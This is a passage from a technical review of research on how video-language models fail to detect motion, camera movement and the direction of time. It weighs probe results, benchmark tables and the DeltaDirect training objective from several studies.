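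A low frame rate can also leave the comparison described above with nothing to match inside a thin shape. Suppose the noise moves four pixels per frame at 30 frames a second, and a letter's horizontal stroke is 40 pixels thick. At one frame a second, the noise moves 120 pixels between frames, so none of the noise inside the stroke in one frame is still there in the next. This may be why people found words harder than pictures at ten frames a second, identifying 35.8% of the words and 80.0% of the pictures. A low frame rate doesn't explain the models' zeros at 30 frames a second, unless the models received only some of those frames.

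The models did much better when the researchers made the motion visible in single frames. They used an older computer-vision algorithm to estimate how each part of the picture moved, and drew the boundaries between different movements onto the frames. Qwen2-VL-7B then identified 51.5% of the videos and GPT-4o 59.1%, though of the 57 moving scenes, Qwen2-VL-7B got only one right and GPT-4o two. A conventional program can therefore extract many of the shapes, and the models can name them from an outline. But the program worked on the frames before the models processed them, and a drawn outline survives shrinking better than fine noise does. So the result doesn't show whether the models failed to compare the frames or received too little of the noise to compare.

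*Time Blindness* attributes the failure to the models' architecture, partly because training didn't help. InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B still scored 0% on new videos after training on up to 1,100 examples. This is weak evidence, because 1,100 videos may be too few to learn an unfamiliar skill, and training can't restore noise that an earlier step has removed. Repeating the test with squares 20 pixels wide, large enough to survive the shrinking, would help distinguish between these explanations.

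### A picture spread over several frames

In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) used ordinary videos but showed only part of the picture at a time. They replaced each frame with four copies, each showing 24 of the picture's 128 vertical strips, or about 19% of the picture, on a black background. The workshop version of the paper gives the share as a quarter instead. The visible strips change from copy to copy, and six copies cover the whole picture. People can follow such a video because each image persists briefly in vision and blends with the next.

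In a second test, each of four frames showed one quarter of a still picture. The pictures had text running through the centre or objects in different quarters, so no single quarter was enough to answer the question. As a control, the models received all four quarters in one image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The strip results come from the questions about time and order.

| | Ordinary video, may decline | Strips, may decline | Strips, must choose | Quarters one after another | Quarters in one image |
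|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 | 92 | not reported | 84 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 8 | 40 | 40 | 76 |
| GPT-5-nano | 57 | 19 | 31 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 45 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 48 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 49 |

Gemini's fall from 74% to 8% comes from a version of the test that allowed the answer "Cannot determine from the video". When it had to choose one of the other answers, its score fell from 80% to 40%. Much of the larger drop therefore seems to come from Gemini declining to answer, so 8% understates what it could make out. The open models scored 2% to 6% even when they had to choose, although picking at random among four or five options should get 20% to 25% right. Losing visual information should lower a score only to chance, so perhaps many of their responses weren't valid choices, or something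 in the videos led them systematically to wrong ones.

Sampling may also have removed some of the strips. The open models received 64 frames per video. A 40-second video at 30 frames a second has 1,200 frames, which masking turns into 4,800, so 64 evenly spaced samples are 75 frames apart. If six sets of strips repeat in order, samples 75 frames apart include only two of the sets, because 75 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 6. The model would receive at most 48 of the 128 strips, however long the video ran. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that the different frame limits affect the comparison, but point out that Gemini did badly even at 24 frames a second.

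The test with quarters is better evidence, since a model can easily take in all four frames. All four models did much better when one image showed all the quarters. Sethuraman and colleagues argue that unfamiliar input would have lowered scores on both versions, so the difference must come from combining frames over time. But if the quarters are in their original places, the single image is an ordinary picture, while a video that shows a picture one quarter at a time is unusual, so the control doesn't rule out unfamiliarity. Both tests measure whether a model can combine frames, which it also has to do to detect motion. They don't measure the use of motion itself, because a viewer could assemble the picture from the frames in any order.

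### Recognising how the camera moves

When a camera turns to the right, everything in the picture moves to the left, and when it zooms in, everything grows. Sethuraman and colleagues imitated these effects by moving or enlarging still scenes. The models had to classify each camera movement as a pan left or right, a tilt up or down, or a zoom in or out. The same scene appeared with every movement, so the models couldn't infer the answer from its content.

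People answered 98% correctly. The eight models scored between 13.7% (GPT-5-nano) and 24.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), compared with 16.7% for guessing. Qwen3-VL-235B came second with 21.3%. Sethuraman and colleagues give a rougher range of 10% to 20% in the workshop version.

The scores below 16.7% are consistent with guessing, although Sethuraman and colleagues interpret them as a sign of bias towards wrong answers. The scores for the separate movements imply 50 clips of each, or 300 in total. Guessing on 300 clips would usually give a score between about 13% and 21%. Six of the eight models fall within that range, Qwen3-VL-235B is barely above it, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly above it.

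The researchers also made more than 200 clips with other settings, using up to 15 seconds of video, 60 frames a second and threefold zoom. Even strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at about 15% to 20%. A version with simulated three-dimensional scenes raised scores by only about two points. Confusing the camera's direction with the picture's direction can't explain the failure either. A model that made this mistake would mix up left and right but could still tell zooming in from zooming out. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised only about a quarter of the zooms.

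### How Qwen2.5-VL processes pairs of frames

Sethuraman and colleagues trace both failures to the vision encoder. Their evidence comes from the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which merges neighbouring frames in pairs before its encoder processes them further. It takes the same small square from both frames, with pixel values p₁ and p₂, multiplies them by two sets of learned weights, a and b, and adds the results. This sum can also be written as

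a · p₁ + b · p₂ = ½(a + b) · (p₁ + p₂) + ½(a − b) · (p₁ − p₂).

The first term depends only on the sum of the two frames, or equivalently their average, and the second depends on their difference. A spot that changes from dark to bright gives the same sum as one that changes from bright to dark, but the difference has the opposite sign. The order of the frames therefore affects only the second term, which is zero if a and b are equal.

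In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the weights applied to the two frames in a pair are nearly the same. Their cosine similarity is 0.996, where 1 means the same pattern. The part of the filters that responds to differences between the frames accounts for about 0.7% of the filters' energy (the sum of their squared weights), or about 8% if measured by size, so it is weak but not absent. The model mostly averages the two frames, which blurs movement within the pair.

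After this step, attention layers exchange information between the squares. In the researchers' test, four frames formed two pairs, each with 1,024 squares. The encoder divides these into windows of 64, and in most layers a square can receive information only from the others in its window. Four of the 32 layers nominally have full attention, but Sethuraman and colleagues measured no attention between the two pairs in any layer, so the encoder never compares the second pair with the first.

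Only the second part of this explanation applies to the strip test. Averaging two masked frames keeps the strips from both, though they are fainter. But a pair contains at most 48 of the 128 strips, so something has to combine three or more pairs. The encoder can't do that, but the language model that receives its output might be able to.

### Whether the information is missing before the language model

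In their workshop paper, Sethuraman and colleagues call the information needed to link the frames "structurally absent from the representation" before the language model starts. The encoder's design doesn't imply this. A later stage could still compute the movement from the positions in each frame, as with LLaVA-Video-7B, whose encoder also handles frames separately. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaging blurs the order within each pair of frames, but the pairs still arrive in order. If the camera pans for eight seconds, the scene is in a different place in each pair.

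The language model can also compare the two pairs. Sethuraman and colleagues found that its attention layers draw on both. In the first layer they examined, 4.1% of the attention went to the first pair and 4.5% to the second, with most of the rest going to text. Information from both pairs is therefore available in the same place, though this doesn't show that the model compares them correctly.

To test the comparison, the researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B a drawing of labelled points joined by lines and asked which points were connected to B. With the full drawing visible, the model correctly answered D and F. When the left half appeared in one pair of frames and the right half in the next, it still found D but missed F, whose line crossed from one half to the other. It made the same mistake with lines from 1 to 10 pixels wide, so poor visibility was not the cause.

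The researchers ran each condition five times and got the same result every time, as expected at temperature 0, where the model chooses its highest-scoring word at each step. The five runs therefore count as one observation, and the line-width test repeats the same missing connection from B to F. In the same split-frame condition, the model also counted objects correctly and answered a question about their positions. Apparently it could combine the contents of the two halves but not match the ends of a line between them. Testing many different drawings would show how general this is.

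Sethuraman and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish four camera movements (zooming in, zooming out, panning left and panning right), so guessing would give 25%. The probes were 39.3% accurate on the encoder's output, 37.8% after the projector and 32.8% to 37.4% at four layers of the language model. The researchers conclude that the encoder never represents camera movement in a usable form. But with 320 test clips, guessing would usually score between 20% and 30%, so all six results suggest that some information about the movement is present.

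The way they prepared the encoder's output also made panning hard to detect. For each pair of frames, they averaged the numbers from all the squares before giving them to the probe. In their main generator, a pan slides the view across a picture repeated side by side, so whatever leaves on one side comes back on the other. The picture contains the same things throughout, only in different places. If f(i) is the number that the encoder returns for square i, moving the picture mostly rearranges these values, and their average,

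[f(1) + f(2) + … + f(n)] / n,

stays about the same whichever way the camera turns. The probe therefore had little chance of telling left from right, even if every square's own numbers showed exactly where the scene was. This can't account for the whole failure. A probe that recognised both zooms perfectly, told them apart from pans, and only guessed the direction of the pans would still score 75%. Zooming was therefore hard to read from the averages as well. Averaging doesn't remove all information about time, since the same kind of probe was 73.1% accurate at telling forward videos from reversed ones.

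Inside the language model, the probes used only the state at the last visual token. The question comes after the video, so at that position the model hasn't yet been asked to identify the camera's movement. It might work out the answer later, while processing the question. One would expect to find that answer at the readout position, which Sethuraman and colleagues didn't probe for camera movement.

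Qwen2.5-VL's design also cannot explain every failure, because LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B has a different architecture and did about as badly on the camera test and the quarters. Sethuraman and colleagues limit their explanation to the Qwen models they inspected. A more direct test would keep Qwen2.5-VL's encoder and projector fixed and train only its language model on camera movements. If the model then recognised movements in new scenes well above chance, the encoder's output must have contained the necessary information.

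## A dot moving left or right

Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment on LLaVA-Video-7B with a simpler kind of movement. They kept the vision encoder frozen and trained the later stages on 100,000 questions about moving shapes. Accuracy on new videos of the same kind rose from 27.6% to 99.7%. Since the encoder had not changed, its output must already have contained the direction of movement. The researchers also traced what happens to this information inside the original model, and studied why the retrained model does worse when photographs replace the shapes.

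### The test and the scores

Each test video contains one object moving left, right, up or down in a straight line at constant speed. The object is either a simple shape, such as a circle, or a real object cut out of a photograph. The background is either a uniform colour or a photograph of a place. There are four sets of videos, one for each combination of object type and background type.

The model receives eight frames and four answer options in shuffled order. The four directions are equally common, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 25%.

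The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. The last column averages the scores on three collections of real footage, where guessing would get 39.7% because some questions have only two options.

| Model | Shapes on plain backgrounds | Cut-out objects on photographs | Average of the four sets | Real videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 39.7 |
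| LLaVA-Video-7B | 27.6 | 25.8 | 25.9 | 43.1 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 36.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.1 | 30.2 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.5 | 51.1 | 57.3 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 66.6 | 41.1 | 49.7 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46.6 | 40.7 | 43.3 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.1 | 50.6 | 53.5 | 53.6 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best but still got more than 40% of the synthetic videos wrong. Increasing model size helped the Qwen2.5 models much more than the LLaVA-Video models. The comparison includes none of the leading models of late 2026.

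Models built for motion did no better. *MotionSight* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues that multimodal models often don't subtract one frame from the next and tend to average away small changes. MotionSight-7B averaged 35.8% on the synthetic videos, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Four other motion models scored between 22.3% and 37.7%.

A cue in the still frames could raise a model's score above 25%. A probe that received only the middle frame of each clip recovered the direction in 41.6% of the videos with simple shapes. One likely reason is that the object has to stay inside the picture. Halfway through a sideways movement, it tends to be near the horizontal center but can be at any height, so an object close to the top edge at that moment is probably moving sideways. Scores in the forties therefore don't show that a model uses motion, though the 69.5% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B is harder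 to explain by still-frame cues. Lee and colleagues instead attribute most of the scores above 25% to biases in the models' answers, but a bias unrelated to the video can't raise the score when all four directions are equally common.

### How the frames enter each probe

The probes on LLaVA-Video-7B were 99.8% accurate on the encoder's output, 96.5% on the projector's output, 98.1% on the visual tokens inside the language model and 95.3% at the readout position. These four figures don't all measure the same thing, so by themselves they don't show that the signal passes through the model almost intact.

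The encoder divides each frame into 729 squares and returns 1,152 numbers for each square. Lee and colleagues averaged these over the squares to get 1,152 numbers per frame, then combined the frames in different ways. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting probes.

| What the probe receives | Shapes on plain backgrounds | Cut-out objects on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Middle frame only | 41.6% | 37.3% |
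| Average of all eight frames | 30.1% | 30.7% |
| Eight frames side by side, in order | 99.1% | 81.2% |
| Last frame minus first frame | 99.8% | 88.8% |

The probe needs the order of the frames, and it scores highest when the frames have already been subtracted. The encoder's 99.8% in the main results matches the last row, which uses subtraction, although the paper describes the probe's input as the frames side by side. For the projector, the side-by-side probe scored 96.7% and the subtraction probe 99.1%, so the main figure of 96.5% is closer to the side-by-side version. Much of the apparent drop between encoder and projector may come from comparing two kinds of probe. With subtraction at both stages, the drop is only 0.7 points.

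Direction can still be recovered after averaging over the squares because SigLIP adds a code for its position to each square before processing it, so the numbers for a dot on the left differ from those for a dot on the right. A linear formula predicted the horizontal position of simple shapes from the averages alone with an R² of 0.985, where 1 means perfect prediction. The probes that barely detected panning in Qwen2.5-VL also used averages over squares. The two results don't contradict each other, because that model has a different encoder and a whole scene sliding past changes the average in a different way from a single dot.

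Position is harder to read in complex scenes. Lee and colleagues reduced the encoder's output to the 50 patterns that vary most from video to video. For shapes on plain backgrounds, these patterns predicted horizontal position well, with an R² of 0.86. For cut-out objects on photographs, the R² was 0.03, although the full output still gave about 0.8. Position is one of the main things that differ among the simple videos, but it accounts for little of the variation among videos with photographs because their scenery and objects differ far more.

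The probe on the visual tokens inside the language model again has separate information about each frame, so the 95.3% at the readout position remains the stronger evidence that the model itself combined the frames.

### Why the direction doesn't become the answer

Lee and colleagues call the difference between 95.3% and 27.6% a direction binding gap, because the model represents the direction but fails to connect it to the right answer option. To find the layer where the answer should have appeared, they used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to the readout state after each earlier layer. The letter chosen this way was right about a quarter of the time at every layer in the untrained model, but became right in the last few layers after training.

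Another measurement shows that the readout state hardly marks the correct letter before training. For each answer letter, the measurement subtracts the average state over all clips from the average over clips where that letter is correct. The longer the resulting vector, the more clearly the state marks that letter as correct. For simple shapes on plain backgrounds, the average length across the four letters at layer 21 of 28 was 0.38 before training and 10.23 after.

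The same measurement at that layer gave an average length of 2.57 for the left, right, up and down vectors before training, compared with 3.36 for the vectors for the object's shape and colour. The average for direction rose to 28.92 after training. A probe can still pick out the small difference that existed before training, but the model's representation of direction was weak as well as badly connected to the answer, which complicates the idea of a binding gap. The model also failed when it could answer in its own words, so matching a direction to a letter can't be the only problem.

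Better prompts didn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues coloured or labelled the edges of the picture, told the model to work out where the object started and ended, and gave it a coordinate grid. The best combination of these scored 34.7%.

They also checked how many questions in the model's training data are about direction. LLaVA-Video-178K, an instruction dataset for this family of models, has 5.7 million question-answer pairs. They selected the 802,700 that contain "left", "right", "up" or "down", and asked GPT-4o which of these require understanding the direction of a movement. GPT-4o selected 51,776, or 0.91% of the dataset.

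The true share is probably lower than 0.91%. When people checked 5,000 examples from a similar dataset, only 19.1% of the questions GPT-4o had selected were about direction, though it had selected 87.5% of the questions that were. If the same rates hold for LLaVA-Video-178K, about 11,000 of its questions, or 0.2%, depend on direction. Lee and colleagues therefore call 0.91% an upper bound, but the count includes only questions with one of the four words, so questions about something turning clockwise or coming towards the camera could be missing.

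About half of the 100,000 questions in their own training set ask directly about direction. So the model was trained on perhaps five times as many direction questions as LLaVA-Video-178K contains, and nearly all of them were about videos where little else was happening. A lack of suitable training is therefore a plausible cause of the failure, but this doesn't show whether the additional questions or the simpler videos made the difference.

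### Direction vectors in simple and complex scenes

The trained model answered 99.7% of the questions about simple shapes on plain backgrounds, but only 61.0% of those about cut-out objects on photographs, which it had never seen in training. To find out why, Lee and colleagues compared the direction vectors from the four sets of videos, again calculating them as differences between averages.

In the late layers of the trained model, the vectors for the same direction of movement pointed nearly the same way in all four sets, with cosine similarities above 0.9. Vectors for opposite movements were nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity between left and right of about −0.9 at layer 21. In the untrained model, it was −0.35 for simple shapes and close to zero in the other three sets. Training on shapes alone therefore gave the model one common way to represent direction.

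The lengths differed. The table gives the average length at layer 21 and the share of correct answers, first for the model trained on direction questions and then for one trained with DeltaDirect, an addition described below.

| Videos | Length, questions only | Correct | Length, with DeltaDirect | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes on plain backgrounds | 28.92 | 99.7% | 28.29 | 99.6% |
| Cut-out objects on plain backgrounds | 20.49 | 81.1% | 20.85 | 85.5% |
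| Shapes on photographs | 18.47 | 75.3% | 21.37 | 86.1% |
| Cut-out objects on photographs | 14.15 | 61.0% | 17.03 | 72.5% |

Sorting all eight cases by length also sorts them by accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the direction correctly in complex scenes but too weakly to produce the right answer.

There is another way to get a short average, though. Suppose every clip's state contains a full-length direction vector, but sometimes for the wrong direction. Let v be the vector for direction d, let p be the share of clips moving that way whose state contains it, and let the errors be spread evenly over the other three directions. The four vectors sum to zero, because each is a difference from the overall average, so the three wrong ones add up to −v. The average over clips that really move in direction d is then

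p·v + [(1 − p)/3]·(−v) = [(4p − 1)/3]·v.

With p = 0.61, this comes to 48% of the full length. The measured length for cut-out objects on photographs is 14.15/28.92, or 49%. The prediction is also close for the two sets in between. Short vectors could therefore be mostly another sign of the same errors rather than their cause.

A result in the appendix suggests that real weakness also plays a part. Lee and colleagues classified each clip by which of the four direction vectors its state matched best. In the trained models, this gave the right direction for more than 79% of the cut-out objects on photographs. If the state pointed the wrong way in only 21% of the clips, the formula predicts a length of about 72%, well above 49%. Some clips seem to have the right direction in their state, but too weakly to determine the answer.

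### Strengthening the direction by hand

Strengthening the correct direction raised accuracy on cut-out objects over photographs from 60.5% to 76.0%, but Lee and colleagues had to intervene at both layers 20 and 21 to get the full 15.5-point gain. Intervening at layer 14 alone raised accuracy by 1.1 points, and at layer 25 alone by 2.4 points.

To check that any strong push wouldn't have the same effect, they tried several changes at layer 21.

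| Change to the readout state | Cut-out objects on photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 60.5% |
| Strengthen the correct direction | 75.1% |
| Add a random vector of matching strength | 61.9% |
| Change only the length of the whole state | 61.8% |
| Write in the opposite direction | 21.9% |

Writing the opposite direction into this part of the trained model's state cut the share of correct answers by nearly two thirds, so this part clearly affects the model's answers. It doesn't fully control them, since about a fifth of the answers stayed correct. Later layers can still use the visual tokens, which may restore the true direction in some of these clips.

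The experimenters took the correct direction from the true label, so strengthening it would help whether the original signal was weak, missing or wrong. The gain therefore doesn't show that a weak signal caused the errors. Even with this help, 24% of the answers were wrong, so there must be another source of error, perhaps in matching the direction to the shuffled options.

A fairer test of whether the direction signal is too weak would strengthen whichever direction is already strongest in the state, without using the label. If accuracy then rose from 61% towards 79%, the state would have held the right direction in the newly correct clips, but too weakly. If accuracy hardly changed, most of the errors would need another explanation.

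### How DeltaDirect trains the projector

Lee and colleagues used their diagnosis to design DeltaDirect, an extra training objective that makes movement more prominent in the projector's output. Let F_t[n] be the list of numbers that the projector returns for square n of frame t. With N squares per frame, DeltaDirect first averages the change from one frame to the next:

δ_t = (1/N) Σ_n (F_{t+1}[n] − F_t[n]).

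Subtracting the first frame from the last cancels out whatever stays the same in both. In the untrained model, a probe on this difference identified the simple shape only 21.8% of the time, compared with 84.7% from a single frame. It still recovered the direction with 99.1% accuracy.

Because the training videos are synthetic, the centre of the object, c_t, is known exactly. The target is the direction of its movement, as an arrow of length one:

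m_t = (c_{t+1} − c_t) / (‖c_{t+1} − c_t‖ + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero when nothing moves. A small linear layer, called the head, predicts this arrow from the averaged change:

m̂_t = W δ_t + b.

The loss is the average squared distance between prediction and target over the T − 1 pairs of neighbouring frames. DeltaDirect adds it to the ordinary loss for predicting the words of the answer:

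L_MVP = [1/(T − 1)] Σ_t ‖m̂_t − m_t‖²,

L_total = L_LM + λ L_MVP,

with λ = 1 in the main experiments.

Suppose a projector returns two numbers for each of two squares. Between two frames, the first square's numbers change by (0.4, 0.2) and the second's by (0.8, 0.0), so the average change, δ, is (0.6, 0.1). If W leaves δ unchanged and b is zero, the head predicts (0.6, 0.1). The dot's centre has moved from (100, 80) to (148, 80), straight right, so the target is (1, 0). The loss is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.17. If the head had predicted (−0.6, 0.1), roughly the opposite direction, the loss would have been 2.57. Training reduces this loss by adjusting the head and the projector, while the language model learns only from the ordinary loss.

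After training, the head is discarded. The model then takes the same input and runs the same computation as before, with different weights.

Most of the improvement comes from the direction questions and not from DeltaDirect.

| Training | Average of the four synthetic sets | Real videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 43.1% |
| Direction questions | 79.3% | 58.6% |
| Direction questions and DeltaDirect | 85.9% | 64.5% |

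Of the 60-point rise on synthetic videos, 53.4 points came from the questions alone and 6.6 from DeltaDirect. Of the 21.4-point rise on real videos, 15.5 points came from the questions alone and 5.9 from DeltaDirect. (Lee and colleagues give slightly different totals in the abstract on the ICML website, 85.4% and 21.9 points.) DeltaDirect helped most with cut-out objects on photographs, where it added 11.5 points.

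It made a larger difference to a much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, in which Lee and colleagues trained every part, including the encoder. It raised that model's synthetic average from 77.7% to 92.4% and its real one from 44.9% to 56.3%. They also tried it on several existing video-language models, and it improved most but not all of them.

### Why the projector was a better place than the readout position

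The readout position seems the natural place for extra training if the model encodes the direction there but can't turn it into an answer. Lee and colleagues tried the motion loss at different stages while training on the same direction questions.

| Where the motion loss applies | Synthetic videos | Real videos |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 79.3% | 58.6% |
| Middle layers of the encoder | 80.4% | 59.3% |
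| Encoder output | 86.1% | 62.2% |
| Projector output | 85.9% | 64.5% |
| Visual tokens inside the language model | 70.0% | 58.3% |
| Readout position | 27.7% | 42.5% |

At the readout position, the extra loss removed nearly everything the model had learned from the direction questions. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that the readout state has to produce the next word, and making it predict an arrow as well interferes with that. Applying the loss at an early layer of the language model even stopped the model from answering properly in the multiple-choice format.

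It also makes sense that the loss wouldn't help much there. It trains the state so that a linear head can read the direction from it, and a linear probe could already do that with about 95% accuracy before training. The direction wasn't connected to the words or letters of the answer, and the motion loss doesn't train that connection. When the motion loss is applied at the projector, the language model receives a stronger signal as input, and the ordinary loss can then teach it to use that signal.

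The comparison is somewhat uneven, however. The readout position has one state for the whole clip, so the loss there can't use the same subtraction between frames. A weight of λ = 1 may also suit the projector but be far too high for a state that produces the answer. The main recipe freezes the encoder, so a loss on the encoder's output couldn't have changed it. The gain in that row implies that the encoder was trainable in that run, or that the set-up differed in some other way. The results show that this loss works well at the projector, but a weaker version might do less harm at the readout position.

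Other tests suggest that making the change between frames available isn't enough. When Lee and colleagues gave the language model the averaged changes as additional tokens, without the motion loss, it scored 80.1% on synthetic videos and 58.0% on real ones, about the same as with the questions alone. The average over all seven tests fell from 76.7% to 70.8% when the subtraction in DeltaDirect was replaced with a layer that received both frames and could have learned to subtract them. A network that could learn to subtract doesn't necessarily do so, at least with this amount of training, which fits Du and colleagues' complaint that models lack inter-frame differencing.

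Using 32 frames instead of eight didn't help either, and the average for DeltaDirect fell to 71.3%. The clips contain one simple movement that eight frames already capture.

### From moving shapes to real footage

The real videos come from three existing collections: 722 clips of someone pushing or pulling an object left or right, 899 clips of people walking, jogging or running, and 403 clips with more varied content and five answer options. The main experiment used no real footage for training.

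| Training | Pushing and pulling (guessing: 50%) | Walking and running (guessing: 50%) | Varied clips (guessing: about 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 50.3% | 26.8% |
| Direction questions | 72.0% | 67.9% | 35.8% |
| Direction questions and DeltaDirect | 80.7% | 74.6% | 38.1% |

The untrained LLaVA-Video-7B's score of 50.3% on people walking and running is surprising. People normally face the way they walk, so a single frame often shows the direction, and a model that relied on appearance should have done well. LLaVA-Video-7B did only about as well as guessing, even when appearance and motion pointed to the same answer. In the table of imaginary models, it is closest to the one that uses neither cue, although a probe can find the motion in its states.

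The gains on the varied clips are small, and at 38.1% accuracy the model still gets most of the questions wrong. Training on direction also had a side effect in one example, where the model trained with DeltaDirect described a cooking video using specific directions of movement that the footage may not have supported. The average score on five standard tests of general video understanding hardly changed, going from 69.4% to 69.8%, but multiple-choice tests don't measure how often a model describes unsupported movements.

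The trained model may have scored higher on walking and running without using motion. Training may have taught it to answer with directions, which it could then infer from the way a person faces. The pushing and pulling clips are better evidence that it uses motion, since a hand on an object can often move it either way. Playing the walking and running clips backwards would separate the two cues, because the person would then face one way and move the other.

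## Videos played backwards

A video of a burning candle shows the wax getting lower, and the same video played backwards shows the candle growing back. Both versions contain the same frames, and each frame looks like an ordinary burning candle, so appearance alone suggests that the candle is burning down in both. Only the order of the frames shows whether the wax is falling or rising. In an example from Sethuraman and colleagues, a video-language model described the reversed clip as a candle burning down while the flame melts the wax, whereas a person said that the wax rises and the candle rebuilds itself.

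As with the toy car, one version isn't enough, so experimenters pair each clip with its reversal and average the two accuracies:

accuracy = ½ (accuracy on forward clips + accuracy on reversed clips).

A model that calls every clip "forward" gets 100% and 0%, which averages to 50%.

People also tend to judge clips as playing forward, though less strongly than models do. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) cites an experiment in which people misjudged 39% of reversed clips but 9% of forward ones, for an average accuracy of 76%.

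A model can sometimes pass a reversal test without following movement, for example by comparing the height of a burning candle in two distant frames. If a clip opens on a demolished wall or an assembled bookcase, the first frame alone may suggest that the clip is reversed. Reversal tests therefore measure whether a model uses the order of events, which is a broader ability than detecting speed or direction.

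### Answers that describe the forward version

In *ArrowGEV* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to find when an event such as opening a door takes place. In the reversed clip the door closes, so there is no opening to find. The model still marked a period that partly overlapped with the reversed event. But asking when an event happens implies that it does happen, so the model may have marked a period because of how the question was worded.

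TempCompass, a test of how well models understand time in videos, contains 95 reversed clips. According to *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026), six of seven models gave the answer that fits the forward version about twice as often as they would if their errors were random. In one clip, a construction time-lapse plays backwards, so the building comes apart, but the models answered "being constructed".

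These errors could come from expecting events to unfold in their usual direction, but a model that couldn't tell the order of the frames would make them too. The same paper does show that models can process reversed videos. A language model can tell the order of frames from the sequence in which their tokens arrive and from a position code attached to each token. When both cues indicated the reversed order, models from two families generally followed the reversed event, with one exception among the smaller models.

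### Anomalies in the scene and in the order

Sethuraman and colleagues also tested whether models notice tampering in videos of everyday activities at home. Some changes are visible in single frames: a computer-drawn car, bus or aeroplane pasted into the scene, a colour tint lasting 8 to 12 seconds, or a few seconds of noise. Others affect the order, which the researchers changed by shuffling five seconds of frames, cutting out 8 to 10 seconds, or mixing in scenes from another video.

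The models had to describe each clip, say whether it contained any anomalies, and answer a question about the kind of anomaly they might find. GPT-4o-mini judged the three responses together, and partial detection counted as correct. The table shows the percentage of anomalies detected.

| | Visible in the scene | In the order |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3 | 30.6 |
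| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 68.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.3 | 2.9 |

Increasing Qwen2.5-VL from 7 to 72 billion parameters nearly tripled its score on visible anomalies but did not change its score on order. Too few frames probably don't explain the low scores on order. The open models received 64 frames, so in a 30-second video about ten would come from the shuffled five seconds, enough to show that the person jumps back and forth.

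The two columns differ in another way, though. Cuts and scene changes are normal in edited video, so a model may notice one without calling it an anomaly. The last question reduces this problem because, for shuffled and cut clips, it includes shuffled frames and abrupt cuts as examples. It's also unclear how many clips in the right-hand column ran backwards, because reversal appears in the prompts and an illustration but not in the list of settings. In one reversed clip, water rises from a cup back into a beaker, and both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano reported nothing unusual.

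A test with rearranged cooking videos, in which someone might serve the food before cooking it, gives clearer evidence that models rely on expectations about how events unfold. The models had to pick the first action, the last action or the whole order from four options, one of which would have been right for the original video. People answered 94.9% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.1%. The other five models scored between 13.6% and 24.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Each action lasts a while and is recognisable from single frames, so the models only had to keep track of the order.

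Sethuraman and colleagues also asked these questions about black screens and unrelated videos. Across all three kinds of video, 56% to 70% of each model's errors matched the usual recipe. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match it a third of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro indicated that it couldn't answer only 9.3% of the questions about ten-second black videos. The models therefore use the usual order when the video gives no evidence, which makes it harder to tell whether they also use it when the video shows a different order.

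In another test, the researchers removed an important action from each of 100 first-person videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct sequence from four options in 70% of cases, but only 38% of its one-sentence summaries described only what was visible. People scored 82% and 78%. The judge rejected a summary for any added detail, including a cause or an intention, so not every rejected summary contained the missing action.

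### Where the probe loses the direction of time

Sethuraman and colleagues trained linear probes to tell forward from reversed clips using the internal states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used 1,300 clips of events with a clear direction, such as pouring, melting or assembling something, and a reversed copy of each. They kept both versions of a clip in the same set, either training or test.

| Stage | Accuracy of the probe |
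|---|---|
| Encoder | 73.1% |
| Projector | 71.3% |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2% |
| Language model, layer 9 | 67.9% |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51.4% |
| Language model, layer 26 | 53.0% |

With 400 test clips, guessing would usually score between 45% and 55%, so the probe found no clear signal in the last two layers. Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that what the language model has learned about events overrides information about the direction of time.

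The drop from encoder to language model is partly due to a change of method, since only the probes at the encoder and projector could compare the frame pairs themselves. Sethuraman and colleagues point this out and rely mainly on the drop between layers 9 and 18, where the probe always receives the state at the last visual token.

Even that drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost the information about what happened. The probe tests for a label, "forward" or "reversed", that the model doesn't need to describe a clip. Suppose the state contains two numbers, s and n. Let s be +1 if the level of something rises in the clip and −1 if it falls, and let n be +1 if that level normally rises and −1 if it normally falls. For example, n is +1 for a glass filling with water and −1 for a burning candle. A clip runs forward when s × n = +1.

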